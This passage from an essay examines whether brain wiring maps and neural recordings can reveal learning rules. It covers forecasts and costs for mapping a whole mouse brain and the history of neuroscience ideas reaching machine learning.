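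This is the best support so far for Byrnes's objection. Even with wiring and activity from the same tissue, the researchers found an effect that more than one learning rule can produce. The finding also weakens the idea of comparing areas, because learning could create the same wiring pattern in two areas. But the study didn't test everything a map could show. It covered only connections between excitatory neurons, whereas the dendritic-error models depend on inhibitory ones, and the researchers weren't looking for error cells.

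### Would unlimited data be enough?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on a machine that people already understand, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. They had a complete map of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that gave the state of each one at every moment. They used three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and studied it while it started each one.

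| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types", some with recognisable jobs | There is only one physical type of transistor |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped every game, and some of the rest stopped just one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen | A few followed brightness closely | Those transistors don't directly control brightness |
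| Averaging the activity of each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing which regions' activity predicts that of others | Some real influences, but at least one important one missing | Engineers know every path that signals take |
| Reducing all the activity to a few patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals are real but don't explain how the chip computes |

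None of this came close to what an engineering student learns about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. Jonas and Kording had complete data, so a shortage of data can't explain the failure. Their study strongly supports Gershman's claim that data don't interpret themselves, and it suggests that a complete connectome may not make the brain's workings obvious.

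Jonas and Kording's chip study is a much weaker argument against Marblestone. The chip doesn't learn, so it has no learning rule to find. Jonas and Kording wanted to know how the finished machine computes, but in a later paper, Kording and Lillicrap advised neuroscientists to study how the brain learns instead. Jonas and Kording also ran standard analyses without starting from a theory of the chip. They suggest that someone who understood binary numbers might find the adding circuit by looking for it, and Marblestone wants to search the cortex in much the same way. Starting a video game is also a poor experiment because it uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording note that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had repeated a single operation.

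They don't dismiss connectomes either. Without the wiring map, they couldn't have simulated the chip at all.

### Why a map can't show learning happen

To map synapses, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, slice or expand it, and photograph it. Each map shows an animal's brain at a single moment, so it can't show how a synapse changed or which signals caused the change.

A single map can still give a few clues about how synapses change. Sometimes one neuron forms two synapses on the same branch of another. Both synapses have had almost the same history of activity, so a rule that depends only on activity should leave them about the same size. If they often differed a lot, chance or some very local signal would have to play a part. But such comparisons can't show whether a neuron's activity settled before its synapses changed, as predictive coding requires.

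That requires observing living animals. Researchers can follow the same neurons, and even some of the same synapses, for days, as the study of lever-pressing mice showed. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest recordings in mice reach about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The methods that cover the most neurons are often too slow to detect single pulses.

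Even a small recording can be useful alongside a wiring map. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained models that had the fly's real wiring. Liu points out that one type of motion-sensing cell preferred opposite directions in two groups of these models, although both groups did the task almost equally well, with average errors of 5.30 and 5.32. The wiring and the task together did not determine the cell's preferred direction, but a recording from that cell type would reveal it. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that many patterns of activity can fit one wiring diagram and recordings from a few neurons can show which is right.

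Francioni and colleagues found error-like signals in the dendrites of neurons in the cortex but couldn't tell where the signals came from. In a useful follow-up, researchers could repeat the task and the recordings, then map the same tissue and trace the inputs to those dendrites. A population of separate error cells would favour the model by Max and colleagues, while inhibitory neurons wired to cancel the expected feedback would favour the dendritic-error models. None of the papers described so far contains this information, and a theorist couldn't deduce it from them. A map of a cubic millimetre would probably be too small, though, because much of the feedback to those dendrites comes from other parts of the brain.

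## When will maps and recordings of whole mammalian brains exist?

Researchers would need a wiring map of most of a mammal's brain to follow feedback from one part of the cortex to another. They will almost certainly begin with the mouse, whose brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres, the volume of a large pea. So far nobody has mapped much more than a cubic millimetre of it in one piece. Forecasts for a map of the whole mouse brain range from the end of 2029 to 2038, mostly because people disagree about how soon software can do the checking that humans now do by hand.

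### From a dead brain to a wiring map

Researchers first soak the dead brain in chemicals that stop decay and hold everything in place. In the standard method, a machine then cuts the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an electron microscope photographs every slice. Software combines the photographs into a three-dimensional image and traces each neuron through it. People then proofread the tracing.

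Each pixel in the photographs has to cover about 10 nanometres in each direction to show the thinnest parts of a cell, according to *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) by Max Schons, a physician and co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*. At that resolution, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ pixels. A mouse brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷, or 500 petabytes at one byte per pixel. Storing the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, according to Andrew Payne's *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024), so a mapping project would have to compress them as they came off the microscopes.

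A typical program for tracing neurons estimates whether neighbouring pixels belong to the same cell and then joins the ones that do. It often splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two into one, because a fibre may run for millimetres through a dense tangle of others. In the MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex, people have thoroughly corrected only about 1,500 neurons. That took more than a million manual fixes, or nearly 700 per neuron, according to *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025).

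Slicing a whole mouse brain would also be difficult. A cube with the volume of a mouse brain would be about 8 millimetres on a side. At the thickness MICrONS used, it would need roughly 200,000 slices, each about 60 times larger in area than the MICrONS ones. If several slices in a row tear or go missing, no fibre can be traced across the gap. According to Payne and colleagues, nobody has yet traced neurons through a block of sliced tissue measuring even one millimetre in all three dimensions.

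### Swelling the tissue and colouring the neurons

Light microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, but they can't distinguish objects closer together than about 200 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this by making the brain bigger. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water. If the tissue grows 20-fold in every direction, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart. The volume grows 8,000-fold (20³), so half a cubic centimetre of mouse brain becomes four litres of gel.

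LICONN, a method published in 2025, combines this swelling with a stain that outlines all the cells. The images look much like those from an electron microscope and show details as small as about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres deep. Researchers can also wash in antibodies to add the molecular labels Marblestone wants. But the outlines are still hard to trace because neighbouring fibres look alike.

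PRISM, from E11 Bio, deals with that problem by giving neurons different labels while the animal is alive. Payne and colleagues injected a mouse's hippocampus with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 harmless proteins. Several viruses infected each neuron at random, so it filled with its own combination of proteins, called a barcode. The researchers then expanded the tissue fivefold and read the barcodes in seven rounds of staining, photographing and washing. Their software used the barcodes first to find the boundaries between cells, and then to rejoin fragments with matching barcodes, even across gaps. With barcodes, it could follow a neuron eight times as far before making a mistake as it could with a single colour.

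That is a large improvement over single-colour images of the same labelled neurons, but PRISM was not compared with the best tracing from electron microscopes. Neurons that took up no virus had no barcode. Payne and colleagues write that PRISM still has to be combined with a stain that shows all the fine structure, as LICONN does, before it can be used for full connectomes.

The barcodes were less distinct than the 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible combinations of 18 proteins suggest, because each protein appeared in only about 20% of cells on average. If the proteins are independent, two neurons match on any one of them with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability 0.68¹⁸, or about 1 in 1,000. In a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with 120,000 neurons, each neuron would share its barcode with about 120 others on average. Payne and colleagues hope to double the number of proteins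 to 36. This would cut the chance of a match to about one in a million and the average number of matches to about 0.1, making barcodes far more useful over long distances.

### Where mapping stands in late 2026

The largest complete map is of a fruit fly. In September 2026 an international team published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). According to the FlyWire project, its October 2024 map of a female fly's brain had 139,255 neurons. The new map also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, still attached to the brain through the neck, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs.

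Even with AI tracing, mapping the male fly took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 32 minutes per neuron, close to the 20 to 30 minutes Schons gives for proofreading a fly neuron. A mouse neuron is far bigger and has more branches, and Schons says proofreading one can take 40 hours or more.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains so far. The largest densely traced piece of mouse brain is the MICrONS cubic millimetre, which is 0.2% of the whole. The largest human piece, from the temporal cortex, is also about a cubic millimetre, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 0.00007% of the brain. The step from a fly to a mouse is much larger than the steps researchers have taken since the first worm map in 1986. It multiplies the number of neurons by about 420, and each neuron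 is much harder to trace.

The next step up is 10 cubic millimetres. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) started the BRAIN CONNECTS programme, which according to Schons aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes one of the programme's projects, in which the institute plans to map 10 cubic millimetres with electron microscopes. The grant record, NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS*, lists an award of $5.6 million for the 2024 fiscal year and an end date of August 2028. If the award were the same every year, mapping 2% of a mouse brain would cost $28 million over five years, though much of that pays for developing the method.

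Two Harvard-led teams had grants to map another 10 cubic millimetres, in and around the hippocampus. The US government cancelled the grants in 2025 as part of its wider dispute with the university, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at MIT who worked on the project, said it was meant to prove that mapping could soon reach the scale of a whole mouse brain. NIH has since reopened part of the programme to new applications, and NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* lists deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027.

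Not everyone in the field is aiming to map a whole mouse brain. Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly map. *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that he now wants to build a service that images many smaller samples for biologists who don't have the equipment, instead of taking on another enormous project. The service won't produce a mouse connectome, but many small maps are more useful than one enormous one for comparing trained and untrained animals, or different cortical areas.

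### Which step holds up a mouse map?

Imaging looks slow at first. LICONN's developers photographed 0.001 cubic millimetres of tissue in 6.5 hours with an ordinary light microscope. For a mouse brain, one such microscope would need

500 ÷ 0.001 × 6.5 = 3.25 million hours, or about 370 years.

But a hundred microscopes working in parallel would finish in less than four years. Light-sheet microscopes already collect pixels about 56 times as quickly, though not yet at a high enough resolution to trace every fibre. If engineers could fix that, one light-sheet microscope would need under seven years. Barcodes would add time, because each round of staining requires another set of photographs.

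Electron microscopes could also map a whole mammalian brain. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 study by the British medical charity Wellcome, is still the main source of cost estimates. As Schons summarizes it, the work would take 20 microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million.

Proofreading is a much bigger problem. Experts who corrected neurons in the human sample spent about 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, a mouse brain would take

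70 million × 3.5 = 245 million hours, or about 122,000 person-years.

Ten thousand people working full time would need 12 years, or 120,000 person-years in total. Wellcome estimated about 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology and put the cost at $7 billion to $21 billion.

The table shows how many millions of dollars different improvements would save. It uses the upper imaging estimate, the $800 million that Payne takes from Wellcome for aligning and tracing the images, and an assumed $50 per hour of proofreading. Payne expects imaging to become ten times cheaper and tracing at least ten times cheaper. The 80-fold reduction in proofreading is Schons's figure for PATHFINDER, a Google program that checks whether a traced neuron has a realistic shape.

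| Improvement | Imaging | Aligning and tracing | Proofreading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 800 | 12,250 | 13,350 |
| Imaging 10 times cheaper | 30 | 800 | 12,250 | 13,080 |
| Tracing 10 times cheaper | 300 | 80 | 12,250 | 12,630 |
| 80 times less proofreading | 300 | 800 | 153 | 1,253 |
| All three | 30 | 80 | 153 | 263 |

Proofreading is the bottleneck for a mouse map. Better automatic checking would save about 90% of the total cost, compared with about 2% for cheaper microscopes alone. After that saving, the other two steps would make up most of the remaining cost and would be worth improving too.

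The proofreading figure is also the least certain. If thorough correction takes 40 hours per neuron, the job grows to 2.8 billion hours, and even an 80-fold reduction would leave a cost of $1.75 billion. Schons estimates that PATHFINDER can process 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If each of those hours needs a person, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours and cost about $370 million, which is a middle estimate. The amount of correction needed depends heavily on what the map is for, since many studies could tolerate errors in a neuron's outermost branches but not an error that joins two cells.

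### The forecasts side by side

In *Mapping the brain for alignment* (Institute for Progress, 2025), Marblestone and Payne hope for a much lower price, writing that a mouse connectome could soon cost nearer to $30 million. Divided among 70 million neurons, that is 43 cents each. At $50 an hour, 43 cents would pay for 31 seconds of proofreading and nothing else, so people could look at only a small fraction of the neurons. An 80-fold reduction wouldn't be enough. The $30 million price makes more sense for a second or third map, when somebody has already paid for the microscopes and the development work. Payne's 2024 roadmap gives tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps $10 million, as the cost of these later maps.

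| Forecast | Date made | What it expects | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome | 2023 | A mouse connectome as a goal for 2033 to 2038 | Targeted investment and far less manual proofreading |
| Payne | December 2024 | A mouse connectome by the end of 2029, at a hundredth of the earlier cost | Tenfold growth in mapped volume and in barcodes every year |
| IFP | August 2025 | A mouse connectome for nearer to $30 million, "in the near future" | Swelling, barcodes, fast light microscopes and automatic tracing all work together |
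| Schons | 2026 | A mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million | The same technologies, with proofreading almost fully automated |

Schons isn't entirely consistent about the price. Later in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions, which is close to the bottom row of the cost table and seems more realistic.

Payne's date is the easiest to check. PRISM's pilot covered 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. If the mapped volume grew tenfold a year, it would reach a whole brain in 4.7 years, which fits a five-year plan beginning in December 2024. That schedule requires about 0.1 cubic millimetres by the end of 2025 and 1 by the end of 2026. But when E11 Bio released the full method in October 2025, several months late, the data still came from the pilot. If the tenfold growth had started then, the map would be finished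 in mid-2030. In late 2026 E11 Bio was still advertising on its *Careers* page for a scientist to make the expanded tissue more reproducible and easier to produce in quantity. This stage is normal for a young technology but early for a project due to finish in three years.

Payne and Marblestone also have a stake in the method they are forecasting, while Wellcome made its estimate before barcodes had been shown to help and before PATHFINDER existed. The best guess is probably between their forecasts. A map before 2030 would require going from 1 cubic millimetre to 500 in three years, while the main public projects are trying to reach 10 by 2028. If they succeed and automatic proofreading works as well on a whole brain as in tests, a mouse connectome in the early or middle 2030s is plausible. It would also need more funding, because none of the grants described above comes close to the hundreds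 of millions of dollars a first map is likely to cost.

Byrnes was more hopeful in 2023, when he thought researchers might have primate connectomes before the end of the 2020s. With three years to go, this looks very unlikely. The biggest densely traced piece of any primate brain is the cubic millimetre of human cortex, and even a marmoset, one of the smallest monkeys, has a brain about 15 times the size of a mouse's. The Allen Institute has a macaque project, but it uses genetic labels to find which distant areas hundreds of thousands of neurons reach. This is valuable for learning how areas connect, and much cheaper than a connectome, but it doesn't show individual synapses.

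A human map is further away. Schons multiplies the mouse figures by 1,000 and estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion. The wait may not matter much for brain-like AGI, because if Byrnes is right that a patch of human cortex works much like a patch of rat cortex, a mouse map would give theorists most of what they could learn from a human one.

### Recording 70 million neurons at once

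Neural recording has improved quickly as well. Schons writes that in the 1980s, researchers could record perhaps five neurons with electrodes, about 200 times a second, which is 1,000 measurements a second. With light microscopes they can now record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements. (He calls this a 1,000-fold improvement, but his figures multiply out to 20,000-fold.) To record every neuron in a mouse 200 times a second would take

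70 million × 200 = 14 billion measurements a second,

which is 700 times more than the current best.

A 20,000-fold increase in 40 years means capacity doubled every 2.8 years. If that rate continued, the remaining 700-fold increase would take about 26 years, until the early 2050s. Other figures are similar. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that measurements per second have increased roughly 100-fold since 2008, doubling every 2.5 years. The Allen Institute says researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago. At that pace, getting from 1 million neurons to 70 million would take 23 years, even without any increase in recording speed.

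These extrapolations are probably too optimistic, because the remaining neurons are harder to reach. Most large recordings use a fluorescent protein that glows when a neuron is active. Brain tissue scatters light, so a microscope can pick out single cells only in the outer millimetre or so, and most of a mouse's brain lies deeper. Researchers can see deeper by inserting a lens or removing the tissue on top, but both damage the brain. The million neurons in today's largest recordings, 1.4% of those in a mouse's brain, are all in the cortex, near the surface, where neurons are easiest to record.

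Electrodes can go deeper and detect single pulses, but each implant records at most about 1,000 neurons. Covering a mouse brain would take 70,000 implants, or 140 in every cubic millimetre, and each one pushes tissue aside. Better software can't solve this problem, as it can with proofreading.

Imaging speed is another limit. At 20 images a second, images are 50 milliseconds apart, so a recording can't show that one neuron fired 10 milliseconds before another. Spike-timing rules depend on such differences. Newer sensors respond to a neuron's voltage and can catch single pulses, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings with these sensors have reached only tens of thousands of neurons.

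Small animals can be difficult too. Schons says the best recordings of *C. elegans* cover about half of its neurons when researchers hold the worm still and less than a third when it crawls. Its head swings by nearly twice its own width every second, and no current program can follow all the shapes its body makes. Young zebrafish work better because they are tiny and transparent. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva while it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. This took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million, and Schons expected the wiring map to be ready in 2026.

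Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to arrive well before complete recordings of them. One proposal is to predict a neuron's activity, instead of recording it, from its shape, connections and molecules, all of which researchers can measure after death. Schons calls the idea speculative. If it works, he thinks a first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, but he allows that it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer.

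Testing learning rules doesn't require getting the activity of nearly all neurons right, as an emulation does. To find where the error-like signals seen by Francioni and colleagues come from, researchers would have to image many cubic millimetres of the same animal's brain, but they might need to proofread only a few hundred neurons carefully. Proofreading 300 neurons at 40 hours each would take 12,000 hours, or six person-years. Such a project could be practical years before anybody finishes mapping a whole mouse brain, provided that imaging and slice handling keep improving.

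## How long have findings about the brain taken to reach machine learning?

In the most famous cases of borrowing from the brain, a finding took 30 to 70 years to become a useful program. Slow computers account for some of that time, though, and in two often-cited cases engineers had the algorithm before neuroscientists had the finding. Even a finished map of a mouse brain would help people build AGI only after someone turned part of it into an algorithm.

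### Six cases with dates

The numbers in brackets are years since the previous step.

| Finding | First algorithm | First practical success | Later landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons as on-off logic devices, 1943 | Perceptron, 1958 (15) | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 (31) | AlexNet, 2012 (23) |
| Cells in the cat's visual cortex, 1959 | Neocognitron, 1980 (21) | LeCun's digit reader, 1989 (9) | AlexNet, 2012 (23) |
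| Second-order conditioning in animals, 1927 | Temporal-difference learning, 1988 (61) | Backgammon, 1995 (7) | Atari games, 2013 (18) |
| Dopamine neurons signal errors in predicted reward, 1997 | Temporal-difference learning, 1988 (9 years before the finding) | Backgammon, 1995 (7) | Atari games, 2013 (18) |
| Replay in the hippocampus, 1994 | Experience replay, 1992 (2 years before the finding) | Atari games, 2013 (21) | None separate |
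| Synapses that stay enlarged after learning, 2009 | Elastic weight consolidation, 2017 (8) | None comparable | None |

Other people would choose some of these dates differently. The first entry is really a mathematical model, proposed by McCulloch and Pitts, rather than a finding. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" as an account of real nervous systems. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added learning by giving each connection an adjustable weight. He drew on Hebb's 1949 proposal for this, which took only nine years to reach a machine.

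The perceptron read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right. It led to little at first, partly because computers were slow and money was short. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert also showed that networks with a single layer of weights had severe limits. Their book set off the first "neural network winter", according to The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*.

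A unit that fires when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold, θ, cannot fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on and stay silent otherwise. To stay silent when both are off, θ must be at least 0. To fire for either input alone, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than θ. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2θ, which is at least θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

An extra layer of units solves this, but researchers had no widely used way to train one until Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues popularised backpropagation in 1986. Quanta Magazine notes that the method didn't come directly from neuroscience. Researchers in 1969 knew that signals in the brain pass through many neurons in turn, but not how the brain trains them all, so engineers had to work out a method themselves.

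### What convolutional networks took from the cat

Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, are the best example of neuroscience helping AI. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the cat visual cortex that each responded to light in one small part of the animal's view. They later described others that kept responding when the stimulus moved slightly.

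Kunihiko Fukushima modelled both kinds of cell in a program, the neocognitron, in 1980. One layer of units detects a simple pattern in each small patch of the image. The next layer pools the outputs from neighbouring patches, so a small shift in the image makes little difference. Repeating this pair of layers lets the network detect edges, then shapes, then whole objects.

The search for a pattern is a convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. In one dimension, with two weights, the output at position *i* is

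*y*ᵢ = *w*₁*x*ᵢ + *w*₂*x*ᵢ₊₁

If the weights are −1 and 1, a row of pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives the outputs 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge after the second pixel. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the 1 moves with it, and the outputs become 0, 0, 1, 0. A pooling unit that takes the largest of the four outputs gives 1 both times, so it detects the edge wherever it is.

Sharing weights also means the network has far fewer of them to learn. A layer of 100 × 100 units, each taking input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, needs only 25 weights if all the units share one set, compared with 250,000 if each unit has its own.

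Gershman went back to Hubel and Wiesel's papers and found that the cells they recorded in cats didn't support this sharing. The units in a convolutional layer are shifted copies of one another. But in the 1959 paper, the cells' receptive fields, the areas of the animal's view that they responded to, differed in shape as well as position. Some had a long, narrow centre with wide flanks, others had a large centre with slit-shaped flanks, and some had lopsided flanks. They ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye and nine to either eye. In a 1974 paper that Fukushima didn't cite, Hubel and Wiesel also reported that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of vision, which is inconsistent with shifted copies too.

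So the biological data contradicted the feature that made convolutional networks practical. An engineer who had copied the cat's visual system more closely would have had many more weights to train and probably a worse program.

Hubel and Wiesel's research on cats may still have been useful. Gershman agrees that Fukushima took inspiration from the visual system, and the local detectors, pooling and stacked layers in Fukushima's network all resemble what Hubel and Wiesel found. Fukushima kept the features that suited images, where the same edge can appear anywhere, and dropped those that didn't. George and colleagues used much the same test to choose features for their vision program. But applying this test requires an understanding of the problem that the cat recordings didn't supply. Engineers were already sliding small edge-detecting filters across images in the 1960s, so they might have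 reached something similar without the cat research, though perhaps later.

### Why it took 53 years to get from the cat to AlexNet

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, suggest that the gap between Hubel and Wiesel's work and modern convolutional networks might have been long because neuroscience and machine learning were poorly aligned. Neuroscientists were trained to improve health or to understand the brain for its own sake, and few people knew both fields well enough to carry ideas between them. The paper's 27 authors include Marblestone, Hawkins, Kording, Lillicrap and Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 network.

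Their explanation fits the first 21 years best. Even then, Fukushima would have had very little computing power if he had started in 1960, and neural networks were out of favour for the last decade of that period for reasons unrelated to the research on cats.

It fits the later years less well. LeCun's network used backpropagation, which most researchers had learned about only three years earlier. By 1989 the main ideas were in place and the network could read handwritten digits. AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, was a much larger network of the same general kind. In between, engineers got faster chips and far bigger collections of labelled photographs. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew by a factor of

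2^(23/2) ≈ 2,900

over those 23 years. No discovery about the visual cortex in 1990 would have produced those chips. At least 23 of the 53 years were therefore mostly a wait for computers and data, and better contact between the fields could have saved at most some of the other 30.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

The second famous case starts with Ivan Pavlov's dogs. A dog that has learned to expect food after a tone will salivate at the tone. If a light then regularly comes before the tone, the dog starts to salivate at the light too, even though the light has never come with food. Pavlov described this effect, called second-order conditioning, in lectures that appeared in English in 1927.

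A rule that compared the light only with the food would never learn this. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton published in 1988, compares each prediction with the next one instead of waiting for the outcome. Let *V* be the amount of future reward that the learner predicts and *r* the reward that has just arrived. The error is

δ = *r* + *V*(next) − *V*(now)

and the learner adds a fraction of δ to *V*(now). (The full version also gives less weight to rewards that are further away.)

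Suppose the tone has reached a value of 1 and the light is at 0. The light comes on, the tone follows, and there is no food. When the tone sounds, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the light's value rises to 0.1. The tone then ends without food, so the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and the tone's value drops to 0.9. The light therefore gains value from the tone, but the effect will fade if the food never returns.

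*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) calls the method's development "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning. Sutton and his collaborator Andrew Barto knew that research well and published a model of conditioning in 1981.

Gershman draws the opposite lesson from the same history. In 1990, Sutton and Barto published another account of conditioning, which used temporal-difference learning but was based on largely the same experiments. He argues that if the experiments had been a powerful source of inspiration, the algorithm should have appeared in 1981. The difference by 1990 was that Sutton and Barto had worked out what problem a reward-seeking learner has to solve. Engineers had also used similar methods before. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program improved its judgement of a position by comparing it with later positions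 in the game.

Gershman's argument isn't conclusive, because a puzzling result can guide someone for years before they explain it. But the case fits Byrnes's view that a framework can still be missing decades after the data are published, even though Sutton and Barto found theirs by thinking about how to build machines that learn.

The evidence from dopamine came later still. Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that received juice after a signal. At first the neurons fired more when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned what the signal meant, the neurons responded to the signal and hardly at all to the juice. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired less than usual when it was due.

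The formula predicts this pattern. Unexpected juice gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the signal has a value of 1, so its unexpected arrival gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice then gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and missing juice gives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made the connection in a 1997 paper, nine years after Sutton published the algorithm and two years after Gerald Tesauro reported expert play by a backgammon program that used it.

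Engineers invented the algorithm too early for the dopamine findings to have inspired it, though people often describe dopamine as a case of neuroscience contributing to AI. The engineers' formula explained dopamine recordings that had been hard to interpret, and the recordings then gave AI researchers a reason to think they were on the right track.

### Experience replay

The deep Q-network, the DeepMind program that learned Atari games from screen pixels, stored its past experiences and later trained on them again in random order. Successive frames of a game are very similar, and a network that learns only from the latest ones tends to become unstable or forget what it knew.

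Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory "directly inspired" experience replay. In those theories, the hippocampus records an event quickly and then replays it during sleep or rest, so that the cortex can learn it gradually without overwriting older knowledge. But Long-Ji Lin described experience replay for learning machines in 1992, three years before the main theoretical paper that Hassabis and colleagues cite. The best-known recordings of replay, in which place cells that had fired together while a rat explored did so again during sleep, came out in 1994. A smaller study had reported a related effect in 1989, and the general idea was older.

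Both accounts could be right about different people. Lin didn't need the recordings to invent the method, but two decades later DeepMind had many methods to choose from. Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who co-wrote DeepMind's 2015 paper on the Atari program, had both trained as neuroscientists. Knowing that the hippocampus seems to do something similar may have made an old technique look worth trying. Neuroscience can save time that way even if it contributes no new algorithm, although nobody can say how much it saved in this case.

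### How much credit does neuroscience deserve?

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025, makes the boldest claim for neuroscience's influence on AI. It opens by saying that AI's major leaps "share a common origin: neuroscience". It lists the perceptron, convolutional networks, temporal-difference learning and the attention mechanism in transformers, and describes each as an insight extracted from a specific neuroscience finding and then engineered into an algorithm.

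Temporal-difference learning doesn't fit that description, because by the paper's own account Sutton and Barto had formalised the dopamine signal independently. The claim about attention is also weak. The sceptical essay in The Transmitter points out that a transformer's "attention" scores how strongly each pair of words in a text is related. Neuroscientists use the word for the way a brain favours some information because of expectations or goals. The transformer's version also multiplies two sets of activity together, which would be hard for real neurons, whereas most neural networks multiply activity by stored weights.

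Gershman concludes that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers but that ideas "flowed mostly in the other direction". A 2026 memo on whole-brain emulation sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning by how much neuroscience contributed to them. It rates the link "strong" if neuroscience was a direct cause, and "weak" if there is a connection but the innovation could plausibly have come from engineering or mathematics alone.

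| Influence | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Strong (2) | 1958: the neural network itself; 1989: convolutional networks |
| Weak (5) | 1988: temporal-difference learning; 1990: recurrent networks; 1992: experience replay; 2011: rectified linear units; 2014: attention |
| None (13) | 1986: backpropagation; 1997: long short-term memory; 2012: dropout; 2013: word embeddings; 2014: the Adam optimiser and generative adversarial networks; 2015: residual connections and batch normalisation; 2017: mixture of experts and transformers; 2020: diffusion models and scaling laws; 2022: learning from human feedback |

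By this count, neuroscience had a strong influence on 10% of the innovations and at least a weak one on 35%. Of the 12 dated 2012 or later, only attention is connected to neuroscience, and only weakly.

The labels need some caution, because the author says an AI model mostly wrote the appendix containing them, and it gives reasons for only a few. Several are also disputable. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of a network's units during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. The memo says neuroscience had no influence on dropout, while Hassabis and colleagues say the random firing of real neurons motivated it. Hinton co-wrote both the original proposal and a fuller paper from 2014. The later paper draws an analogy from biology rather than neuroscience, comparing dropout with sexual reproduction, which also breaks up combinations that work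 only together.

Word embeddings are another example. They represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. The memo finds no influence here either, but Hassabis and colleagues trace the idea to cognitive scientists and neuroscientists in the 1980s, who modelled the mind with networks of simple units partly because the brain seemed to work that way. They give a similar ancestry for long short-term memory, a type of network that can hold information over many steps.

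A more serious problem with the memo's count is that it treats every innovation as equally important. The Adam optimiser, for example, is a better way of choosing how far to change each weight in a network during training. Like most of the list, it would have no use if nobody had built networks with weights. For many years, leading AI researchers preferred programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. The people who kept working on neural networks often did so because brains were evidence that such networks could be intelligent. If that conviction brought deep learning forward by even a few years, it may have mattered more than many of the later entries combined.

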